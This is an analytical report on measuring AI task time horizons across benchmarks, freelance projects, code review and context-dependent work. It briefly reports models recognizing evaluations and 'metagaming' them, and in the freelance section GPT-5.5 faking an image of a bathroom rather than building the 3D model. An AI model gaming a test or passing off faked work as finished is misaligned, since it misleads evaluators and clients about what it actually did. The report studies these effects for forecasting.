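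Models newer than GPT-5 have also recognized that they were being evaluated. In its June 2026 report, METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, and that it reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" in evaluations and in training. Metagaming means reasoning about the test or its scoring instead of the task.

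This evidence doesn't show how much recognizing a test affects the measured horizons. A model that passes without cheating can do the task, even if it knew it was being tested, so recognition is a weaker reason than cheating to think horizons overstate ability. Recognition matters more when judging whether the model would work as well for an employer. METR could estimate the effect by comparing runs of the same task in which the model mentions a test in its reasoning with runs in which it doesn't, or by giving the model two versions of a task and making only one look like an evaluation.

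## Horizons measured on other kinds of work

If the growth in METR's horizons came from something peculiar to its task suite, horizons on other tasks should grow more slowly or not at all. Since 2025, several groups have measured horizons on other tasks, and most found exponential growth at a similar rate, although horizons in some domains were far shorter. On the broadest samples of paid work, however, the time a task takes a person poorly predicted whether an AI could do it, so a horizon means little there.

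### METR's comparison of existing benchmarks

Kwa and Cheng made an early attempt to measure horizons on other kinds of work for METR in July 2025. They used nine benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some way of estimating how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new experiments.

Few of the benchmarks came with measured human times, so Kwa and colleagues had to estimate the rest. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they averaged two experts' time annotations. For a 15-question mathematics contest, they divided the three hours that contestants get among the questions. Kwa attempted 28 problems from another mathematics benchmark and got 24 right. For competitive programming, Kwa used remembered practice times of about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. For OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer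 from screenshots, they used the lengths of recorded demonstrations, increased to account for a human success rate of 72%.

Kwa and Cheng fitted METR's logistic curve to benchmarks that reported results by difficulty. For those that reported only an overall score, they assumed the average slope from METR's suite, 0.6 per doubling, and solved for the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%.

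Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's tasks clustered between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months computer use was about two years behind. Inaccurate clicking may account for part of the gap, since OSWorld's creators found it in more than 75% of the failures they examined. That explanation fits WebArena, another computer-use benchmark, less well, because agents there could read the structure of a web page directly. Ho of Epoch AI noted that OSWorld's tasks were simple, taking people a median of about 112 seconds, yet the best systems of 2025 completed only a little over 40% of them.

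Driving was the one domain with clearly slower growth. Kwa and Cheng treated an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task, and used reports from a website that tracks Tesla's driver-assistance software. The horizon doubled about every 20 months. If one horizon doubles every four months and another every 20, the ratio between them grows more than fivefold each year. But the 20-month figure covers only Tesla's software. Kwa and Cheng thought Waymo was probably far ahead, but Waymo had not published the data they needed.

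They also dropped results from benchmarks where, for most models, success depended too little on human time (a slope below 0.25 per doubling), because they considered a horizon meaningless there. Video comprehension failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Answering a question about a longer video does not necessarily require more steps of reasoning.

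The agreement among the other domains is evidence that METR's suite is not a fluke. It's weaker evidence about work in general because, as Kwa and Cheng acknowledged, the other benchmarks probably share two biases of METR's suite: their tasks are easy to train on and tend to test skills that are about to improve. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly featured in these benchmarks.

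### Written tasks from thousands of jobs

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested models on tasks much closer to ordinary employment. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks that GPT-4 estimated a language model could speed up by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words.

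People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, not knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. The study collected about 61,000 ratings of answers to some 12,000 examples.

The models reached a rating of 7 or more 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to METR's data, the drop was 1.08, which would reduce 60% to 34%. The difference is probably larger for individual models. METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling is about 2 per tenfold increase, whereas most single models in the survey had curves no steeper than the curve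 for all models combined.

This difference in shape matters for forecasts because it determines how a gain in AI ability changes success rates on tasks of different lengths. If the curve is steep, a modest gain takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks within a band of lengths, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, the same gain raises success a little on tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide. Workers would have more warning of a rising tide, but few kinds of written work would remain out of AI's reach.

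A flat curve also makes the horizon depend heavily on the chosen success rate. On the survey's combined curve, the 50% horizon is about 100 hours and the 80% horizon is under three seconds. In METR's units, the slope is 0.08 per doubling, far below the 0.25 at which Kwa and Cheng stopped calculating horizons.

The same problem affects the growth rate. Mertens and colleagues found a doubling time of only 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. At that rate, the length of task that the best models complete 60% of the time would grow from one and a half hours in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70 hours in the third quarter of 2025. Yet over the same period, success on one-and-a-half-hour tasks rose only from 60% to a little over 70%. If the trend continued, the 60% horizon would reach a working month around the end of 2025, but AI had not transformed the economy by then.

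The log-odds give a better comparison. With a slope of 0.08 and a doubling time of 2.7 months, they rose by about 0.36 a year in the survey, compared with about 1.7 a year on METR's tasks. By this measure, progress was nearly five times slower on the occupational tasks, although the horizon doubled faster. Mertens and colleagues recognised the problem and preferred to track success rates, which they projected would reach 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030 if progress continued at the same pace. They regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power and algorithmic improvement may slow.

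It's less clear why the curve is so flat. The absence of very short tasks doesn't explain it, since METR's slope was still 0.99 after Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data. Errors in the raters' time estimates could account for the whole difference only if they were typically more than fivefold. Mertens and colleagues think the more important cause may be that real jobs involve tasks that are less clear-cut and a wider mix of knowledge than software engineering does.

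One of the survey's own results counts against the simplest version of that explanation. Computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase, almost the same as the survey as a whole, so the format may matter more than the subject. A model that can write a 700-word answer to a description of a week-long programming project may be unable to carry out the project. Disagreement among raters about what a manager would accept could also have flattened the curve, and it would have made yearly progress look smaller too. The survey is good evidence that AI can write acceptable answers across most occupations, but it hardly tests whether an agent can sustain progress on a long job.

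### Estimating human times without timing anyone

Two projects in 2026 tried to avoid the cost of timing people. *WeirdML time horizons* uses 17 unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising a shape among scattered points. For each problem, the AI model being tested must write a program that runs in under two minutes. Each score threshold, from 25% to 95%, counts as a separate task. Four AI models estimated how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each threshold.

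The resulting horizon grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. The growth rate is close to METR's, but the horizon for Opus 4.6 is about three times as long. The benchmark's creator had separately guessed the human times for three of the problems, and those guesses were a third of the models' estimates for the easiest scores and an eighth for the hardest. Adjusting for them cut the horizons by a factor of three to eight and lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. The doubling time changed because the correction was larger for harder tasks. Errors that grow with difficulty could also distort METR's trend where it relies on estimated times.

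Human time was also an imperfect guide to difficulty within this benchmark. GPT-5 had shorter horizons for high scores than for low ones, even though the time estimates should have accounted for the extra work. A high score on one problem may require a clever idea, while a low score on another may require only a lot of routine code. Both could take a person the same time, but the routine code would be much easier for a model.

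In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) used models' results to infer how long tasks take humans, instead of asking people to estimate the times. They pooled results from METR's original suite with those from four other benchmarks, covering software repairs, machine-learning competitions, security contests and professional tasks from 44 occupations. They then used item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models had solved it. On METR's tasks, difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time and accounted for 81% of the variation in that logarithm. They used this relationship to assign human times to the tasks in the other benchmarks.

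In the security contests, 92% of the assigned times that could be checked were within a factor of two of the fastest human team's time, although the check covered only problems that at least one model had solved. The best model had a horizon of about two hours, and horizons were doubling roughly every six months.

This result supports METR's trend less than it seems to, because BRIDGE takes its conversion from difficulty to hours from METR. If accounting tasks took people ten times as long as METR tasks that are equally difficult for an AI, BRIDGE would still assign them the METR tasks' shorter times. BRIDGE does independently show that ability rises steadily when more benchmarks go into the estimate. The curves for machine-learning competitions and professional tasks were much flatter than those for METR's tasks and software repairs. This agrees with the survey of occupational tasks, though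 here an AI judge scored the professional work.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly past jobs that freelancers had done for clients. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean was 28.9 hours and $633. An agent receives the brief and the client's files and has to produce the finished work, which is more demanding than giving a written answer.

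Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind the test, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators on its leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In October 2025 the best agent met the standard on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic, such as amateurish drawings, videos that stopped early, and a house that changed shape from one view to the next.

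By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The odds of success rose 27-fold in just over a year, or by 3.3 in log-odds. On METR's tasks, the log-odds would rise by only about 2 over a year, even at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. The gains on these projects are hard to reconcile with the view that AI is improving only on tidy tasks that a program can score, because no program can reliably score them. Most of the projects also fall outside software, and the organisers keep 230 of the 240 private.

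Some of the rise came from giving the agents more resources. The early tests allowed $30 of computing per project. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also gave agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise the work. A forecaster estimating what AI can do for a client should count the gains from these resources, because a client could use them too. But the forecaster shouldn't attribute the whole increase to the models or expect a similar boost every year.

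The organisers also tested whether an AI could replace the human evaluators. They tuned an automated judge to match the human results for four older models, which had succeeded on 3.3% of projects. The judge then passed far too many of the newer models' projects, including 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with the 8.3% that people passed. Measured in log-odds, using the judge would have roughly doubled the apparent improvement over the older models. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. Automatic scoring can therefore exaggerate the rate of progress as well as the level of performance, because newer models are better at producing work that looks finished.

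Converting these results to a time horizon would be a mistake. Kwa and Cheng's shortcut for overall scores would turn 2.5% into a horizon of about five minutes and 41.3% into about seven hours, an apparent doubling every two months. But the shortcut assumes that longer projects are harder for agents, and in the mid-2026 results, success was flat or rose slightly with human time. Agents struggled to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but could finish some digital art that would take a person hours. Nguyen and Fithian define a horizon only where success falls steadily as tasks get longer, so by their definition these projects have no horizon.

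The index also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. The professional who did the work supplied the brief and files the agent needed, so the agent never had to ask a client what they wanted. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involved dealing with people, such as tutoring, and those whose results took time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming, which was hard to evaluate on their platform. Agents are strong programmers, so leaving out this work may make the overall success rate lower than it would be across all remote freelance work.

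Even at 41.3%, a client would have to reject most of what the agent delivered. The standard is also lower than an employer's in one respect, since a freelancer does not need to know how a particular organisation works. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two in the title, on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

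### Whether domains differ in level or in slope

The table compares the measurements. The dates refer to the models that reached each level, several of which are now far behind the frontier.

| Domain | Level | Doubling time | Source of human times | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | Expert annotations, exam limits, Kwa's own times | 2025 |
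| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter than the row above | Similar to the row above | Mainly recorded demonstrations | 2025 |
| Tesla driver assistance | Based on driving time between interventions | About 20 months | Distance and assumed speed | 2025 |
| Written occupational tasks | Over 70% success on tasks of 1.5 hours | 2.7 months, but unreliable | Workers' estimates | 2025 |
| Unusual machine-learning problems | About 38 hours, or 3 to 8 times less after adjustment | 4.8 months, or 5.7 after adjustment | AI models' estimates | February 2026 |
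| Five pooled benchmarks (BRIDGE) | About 2 hours | About 6 months | Model results, calibrated on METR's tasks | 2025 |
| Freelance projects | 41.3% success, no valid horizon | None | Freelancers' own reports | November 2026 |

It is well established that horizons are longer for some kinds of work than for others, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. But if horizons grow equally fast in two kinds of work, even a hundredfold gap between them delays the forecast date by only about two years at the recent pace.

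Differences in slope are harder to measure than differences in level and could matter more. A horizon that doubles every two months, the fast end of the range, grows 4,096-fold in two years, while one that doubles every six months, the slow end, grows 16-fold. The ratio between them would widen by a factor of 256, which is more than the hundredfold difference in level. Many of the benchmark estimates are too noisy to show whether such differences in slope are real, and Tesla's driver assistance is the only clear case of slow growth in the set. Kwa and Cheng had too few domains with short horizons to know whether lagging skills usually catch up.

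For broad samples of work, yearly gains in success are more informative than doubling times, and they vary widely. The log-odds of success rose by 0.36 a year on written occupational tasks up to 2025, and by 3.3 on freelance projects over the following year. Much of that ninefold difference may come from the dates, the agents' tools and the standard for success, so it doesn't show that design work is intrinsically easier to automate than office work. But because the gains differ so much, a forecaster can't assume that METR's slope applies to the rest of the economy from a lower starting point.

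## Experiments on messy work and weak feedback

Freelance projects, office tasks and METR's programming problems differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why AI does better on some than on others. A few studies avoid some of these differences by staying within software and AI research. They either compare tidy tasks with messier ones of the same length or have both a program and a person judge the same work. Messiness here means the features of real work that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, weak feedback, changing conditions and irreversible mistakes.

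### Messiness within METR's own tasks

Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original suite for 16 such features and gave each task one point for each feature it had. Some features concern the setting, such as whether resources are limited, whether the environment changes while the agent works, and whether the agent must coordinate with others in real time. Others concern feedback, such as whether the agent can check its own work and whether the instructions explain the scoring. A task also got a point if it was novel, and another if the agent had to search for information.

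Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not explain. Near a 50% success rate, a drop of eight percentage points lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.3. On a success curve of average slope, that is the same as making the task about one and a half times as long.

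The researchers then split the tasks into a less messy and a messier group and tracked how often successive models succeeded in each. Success rates rose at a similar pace in both groups, with no plateau in the messier one. This result is useful to anyone extending the METR trend because it suggests that messiness shortens the horizon without slowing its growth.

But the tasks were not very messy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The messier group was therefore messy only compared with self-contained programming problems, and the two groups together held only about a hundred tasks. A program graded all the tasks, so the analysis could not show how AI performs when success is a matter of opinion.

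A forecaster could still extrapolate from METR's tasks to research papers. A paper scores six to 12 points higher for messiness than the average task in the suite, and if each point shortened the horizon as much as it does among METR's tasks, the horizon for writing papers would be three to six doublings shorter. This assumes that the effects of the messy features add up, but they may well compound, since an unclear goal does more damage when the agent also gets no feedback on whether it has understood the goal.

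The choice of features is another weakness. The researchers picked them partly because they expected models of the time to find them difficult, so the selection itself caused some of the drop in success. It could also have affected the comparison over time. If the list captured weaknesses particular to early models, later models that had overcome them would seem to be catching up on messy work in general, even if they still failed for reasons not on the list.

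Kwa and colleagues also examined the causes of failure in 31 runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that had not worked, while o1 did so only twice. GPT-4 failed eight times because it gave up too early, and o1 failed 16 times for that reason, though o1's failures came from harder tasks. The newer model was much better at recovering from mistakes. Agents still seemed to struggle when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to find relevant information themselves.

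Similar weaknesses appeared in much stronger models. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR nevertheless judged the model to be roughly on trend. It also thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

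### Code that passes its tests

Even a well-defined programming task has standards that its tests don't cover. A test can check that a program returns the right answer, but its maintainers also care whether they will be able to understand and change the code next year.

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks took people about 80 minutes on average. Claude's solutions passed the projects' own tests in 38% of cases, but when METR's researchers read the code, they found that none of it was ready to merge into the main version of the software without further work.

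Many of the defects were outside the core task. The agent had written too few tests, left out documentation, broken formatting rules or produced code that would be awkward to maintain. Some solutions also lacked part of the required behaviour.

The 38% pass rate is about what METR's ordinary measure would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so on a curve of average slope it should complete 43% of 80-minute tasks. The horizon predicted quite well how often the code would pass its tests, but passing them was a poor guide to whether a project could use the code as it stood.

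How bad this is for automation depends on how long the work takes to repair. METR estimated that a solution that passed the tests would need another 20 to 30 minutes of a person's time, about a third of the time for the whole task. None of these solutions met the standard for merging, so a company could not have used them without a programmer, but a programmer willing to review and finish them might still save time.

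With 18 tasks, METR could not measure a low rate of mergeable work precisely. If the true rate were one in ten, a sample of 18 would still contain no mergeable solutions about 15% of the time. METR also tested only one model, so the experiment could not show whether the gap between passing tests and finishing the job was growing.

METR followed it with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a standard benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, filtered so that each problem is well specified and a program can check the answer. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from its results, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. They suspected that the time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench repairs were too low. The maintainer study instead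 measured how many of the passing repairs the people in charge of the code would accept.

Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests. The software blog emptysqua.re lists the reasons as violating a project's conventions, breaking unrelated code and not really fixing the bug. The first is a matter of style, but the other two are errors that the tests missed.

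Maintainers are inconsistent judges too. In the study, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. The estimate that they would reject half of the agents' patches already allows for this inconsistency.

However, the agents had only one attempt. Human contributors usually get comments on a first draft and revise it, and according to emptysqua.re, agents might also succeed after some discussion with the maintainers. Many of the rejected patches may have been acceptable after one round of comments. The study is therefore a good reason to discount benchmark scores as a measure of finished work, but weaker evidence that half of the repairs were beyond the agents' ability.

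The study also measured change over time, which is rare. The share of patches that maintainers would have merged rose more slowly than the share that passed the tests, with a difference of 9.6 percentage points a year. METR considered this result only suggestive. A difference in percentage points is also hard to convert into a difference in growth rates, because both shares follow an S-shaped curve and may be at different points on it.

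### Work that only a person can grade

The few judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 report have no automatic test. Kinniment and colleagues chose work relevant to automating AI research, in which a researcher may spend months on an experiment before learning whether it was worth running.

When AI models designed evaluations for METR's own research, METR's staff graded the designs and found none of them useful. But models had improved on this kind of task. METR had rated them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", Newsroom America reports, drawing on an article in MIT Technology Review.

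Perhaps a model could be above the bar without producing a useful design because METR sets the bar at a competent design and expects more of one it would spend its own time on. Whatever the reason, a forecaster with short timelines can point out that models went from clearly failing to roughly passing within a year, while a sceptic can point out that this year of rapid progress did not produce a single evaluation METR wanted.

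The graders are METR staff who design evaluations for a living and know what they need, so they are hard to impress with a proposal that merely looks professional. This matters because newer models are good at producing work that looks finished, as the automated judge for the freelance projects showed. But these graders reflect the needs and tastes of one organisation, and a design that METR has no use for might suit someone else. Their standards can also shift over a year as models improve.

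Models did worse than people on the other task, which was to score philosophical arguments. This task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test that draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. METR (2026) had used it in its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, along with Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Three weeks later, METR (2026) used the argument test on Claude Opus 5.5.

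Judging arguments is a reasonable stand-in for part of a researcher's job, since someone has to decide which objections to a plan are serious before there is any data. But if people supplied the reference scores, a model gets credit for agreeing with them and would lose marks for noticing a flaw they missed. In programming tests, whether the program runs is at least a matter of fact.

METR has begun to separate the two kinds of work in its conclusions about individual models. METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks that a program can check quickly. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. METR based the comparison mainly on one contest in training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit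 METR's text before METR approved the final version.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move to more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, told MIT Technology Review in remarks that Faisal quotes that judgment-laden tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish, which is a reason for caution in either direction.

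Adding more tasks would not fully solve the problem. Estimating a time horizon requires a human completion time for each task, a clear line between success and failure, and enough tasks of different lengths to fit a curve. Grades such as "borderline above the bar" rank models but do not show how far apart they are, so nobody can say whether the past year's improvement equaled one doubling of the horizon or five.

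### A fixed penalty or a slower trend

Both sides can accept that agents do worse on messy work, but they disagree about how the gap changes as models improve. One view is that messiness works like extra task length, putting messy work a fixed number of doublings behind tidy work and delaying automation by that many doubling times. The other is that performance on messy work follows a separate, slower trend, because developers can train models directly on tasks that a program can score but have no comparable method for other tasks.

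Adding messiness to METR's curve makes the difference exact:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + g·y − b log₂(t) − c·m − d·m·y

Here y is the number of years since the starting date, m is a task's messiness score, and g is the yearly gain in log-odds on perfectly tidy tasks. The constant c is the starting penalty for each point of messiness, and d is how much that penalty grows each year. Messy work stays c·m/b doublings behind if d is zero, and falls another d·m/b doublings behind every year if d is positive.

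A single measurement can reveal the total penalty but cannot separate c from d. The most striking results in this area, no mergeable solutions out of 18 and no useful evaluation designs, do little to settle the argument because they show only how far performance on messy work lags at one moment.

The next table shows how the possibilities would diverge in a hypothetical case. The tasks are all the same length, and half of an agent's solutions now pass the tests, while a quarter would also satisfy a human reviewer. The log-odds of passing the tests rise by 2 a year, which is about the recent pace on METR's tasks. The last row adds a third possibility, in which reviewers keep rejecting half of the solutions that pass.

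| Share of solutions | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Satisfy a reviewer, fixed penalty | 25% | 71% | 95% |
| Satisfy a reviewer, log-odds rise half as fast | 25% | 48% | 71% |
| Satisfy a reviewer, half of passes always rejected | 25% | 44% | 49% |

Under a fixed penalty, reviewers reject a smaller share of passing solutions as models improve, and after two years they accept nearly all of them. The last row, in which reviewers always reject half of the passing solutions, would be much worse for automation than either of the usual readings. The agent would never satisfy reviewers more than half of the time, even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no 50% horizon for acceptable work. The maintainers' rejection of about half of the passing patches therefore amounts to a fixed penalty only if that share shrinks as models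 improve.

The yearly shortfall of 9.6 points in the maintainer study fits more than one of these rows. If the pass rate rose from 25% to 50%, the reviewers' acceptance rate would rise from 10% to 25% under the table's fixed penalty. That gain is ten points smaller, even though both rates grew equally fast in log-odds. If the pass rate instead rose from 50% to 75%, the same penalty would take acceptance from 25% to 50%. Both gains would then be 25 points, so a shortfall would indicate that acceptance was growing more slowly. The conclusion depends on the pass rates of the models compared and on noisy judgments by four people.

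The messiness analysis in METR's paper remains the best direct evidence for a fixed penalty. In this and other checks, Kwa and colleagues found little sign of slower trends on somewhat more realistic tasks, but they did not rule out meaningfully slower trends on the work AI would have to do to replace software engineers.

There is a plausible mechanism for a slower trend, and both the benchmark results from Epoch AI and the company records that Naam cites fit it. There is less evidence from controlled comparisons. Evaluation design is the only judgment task with a published comparison over time, and models improved noticeably at it in a year.

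METR could get better evidence from its existing tasks by repeating the messiness analysis on TH1.1 and TH2 with models released since early 2025. The original analysis covered only about the first year of the faster growth that seems to have begun in 2024, so it was a weak test of whether growth also sped up on messy tasks. If growth sped up because developers trained models on checkable tasks, a gap should have opened since then between the messier and less messy tasks.

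A more direct experiment would give agents the same task in two versions, one with a precise description and tests they could run, and the other with a vague request and no tests. Giving both versions to every leading model since GPT-4 would show whether the penalty had stayed the same. Using the same underlying task would rule out most explanations other than unclear goals and missing feedback, but the experiment would not reproduce a project in which conditions keep changing.

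The same human reviewers should grade old and new models' work together, without knowing which model produced it. Otherwise, a change in the reviewers' standards could be mistaken for a change in the models. The reviewers should also see human work mixed in, as the maintainers did, and agents should have a chance to revise their work. Recording how long a person needs to fix each rejected solution would express the results in units of time, which grading against a standard does not.

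The number of tasks also matters. In the table, a fixed penalty and a trend half as fast lead to acceptance rates of 71% and 48% after a year. With five tasks, the sampling error on either figure would be around 20 percentage points, so the two outcomes would be nearly indistinguishable. With 50 varied tasks, the error would be about seven points, small enough to tell them apart most of the time. METR has only a few judgment tasks so far, and each one takes up evaluation designers' time.

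## Experiments on work that depends on context

A task with a clear goal and a quick test can still be hard for an outsider. METR favours tasks that need little background and measures their length by how long capable newcomers take, but in most paid work, people already know the code, their colleagues and the purpose of the task. An agent that matches a newcomer on four-hour tasks may match an insider only on jobs that the insider finishes in half an hour. METR's horizon would then overstate how much of an employee's work the agent could take over.

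Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, a software maintainer may guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation prefers a quick patch or a thorough repair.

### The same repairs by contractors and maintainers

To see how much context matters, METR took five recent issues from one of its own code repositories and split one of them in two, making six jobs. Its staff had fixed the issues in their normal work. Outside contractors attempted four of the jobs, and the maintainers scored the results as they would a colleague's code, from 0 for a fundamentally wrong approach to 1 for code they could merge unchanged.

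| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 1 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue (slightly altered for the contractor) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

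Three models also attempted the jobs. Each model's success rate on a job can be predicted from its horizon on METR's main suite and a success curve of average slope. The prediction depends heavily on whose completion time is used as the job's length.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 56% | 13% | 9% |
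| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 minutes | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The contractors' times predict the scores much better, which supports the objection that METR's horizons are measured in newcomers' hours. The close match may be partly luck, though, because there were only four jobs, the results were uneven, and contractors and models struggled for different reasons. Claude solved the third job every time, but no model completed the comments job in about 30 attempts. Contractors often did not know the tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider codebase.

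Context also affects whether handing a job to an agent saves time once someone has checked the work. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score an attempt, which is 4% of the time the first job took a contractor but 70% of the time it took a maintainer. If a person has to redo every failure, handing over such a job saves a contractor time when the agent succeeds more than 4% of the time, but saves a maintainer time only when it succeeds more than 70% of the time. The maintainer's threshold is probably lower for a real five-minute job, because easy issues took less time than average to check.

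### Whether newcomers lose a multiple or a fixed amount

If insiders are always five to 18 times faster than newcomers, an agent with a four-hour horizon on METR's scale has a horizon of only 13 to 48 minutes in insiders' time. A horizon of one working week becomes two to eight hours. An agent therefore needs 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings to reach a given horizon in insiders' time, which delays a forecast by eight to 15 months at the recent doubling time and by 16 to 29 months at the original one.

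But the four repairs also fit a different rule, in which newcomers lose about 80 minutes finding their way around, however long the job is. The contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers, a similar amount whether the job took a maintainer five minutes or 20. The two rules predict similar times for short tasks but very different times for long ones.

| Horizon in newcomers' time | Insiders 5 times faster | Insiders 18 times faster | Insiders 80 minutes faster |
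|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 4 hours | 48 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 40 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes | 38 hours 40 minutes |

METR's small check of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of open-source repairs, supports the view that unfamiliarity with the code adds a fixed amount of time to a task, whatever the task's length. The benchmark's time labels assume an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR gave six of the repairs to people without that preparation. Four repairs labelled as under 15 minutes took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, on average about eight times METR's estimate from the labels. Two repairs labelled as one to four hours took between two and three hours each, so the newcomers lost little or no time on those.

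If newcomers always need the same 80 extra minutes, horizons in insiders' time should grow faster than METR's for a while, because those minutes matter less as tasks get longer. A horizon that grows from 90 minutes to four hours in newcomers' time doubles 1.4 times, but in insiders' time it grows from 10 minutes to 160, which is four doublings. Horizons on SWE-bench caught up with METR's in this way. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 minutes and 39 minutes. Developers' efforts to improve on SWE-bench could also have caused this.

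On this evidence, context seems to weaken the long-run forecast less than the ratio of five to 18 implies. But none of these comparisons involved a task that takes an insider a week, and learning to find one's way around a repository is only a small part of learning a job. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate that onboarding lasts from a few weeks to more than a year. If a project relies on knowledge that takes a month to acquire, an agent with a one-week horizon may fail before it can use that knowledge. Unlike a worker who remembers the project, an agent that starts each task afresh also has to learn it again every time.

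### Developers working on their own projects

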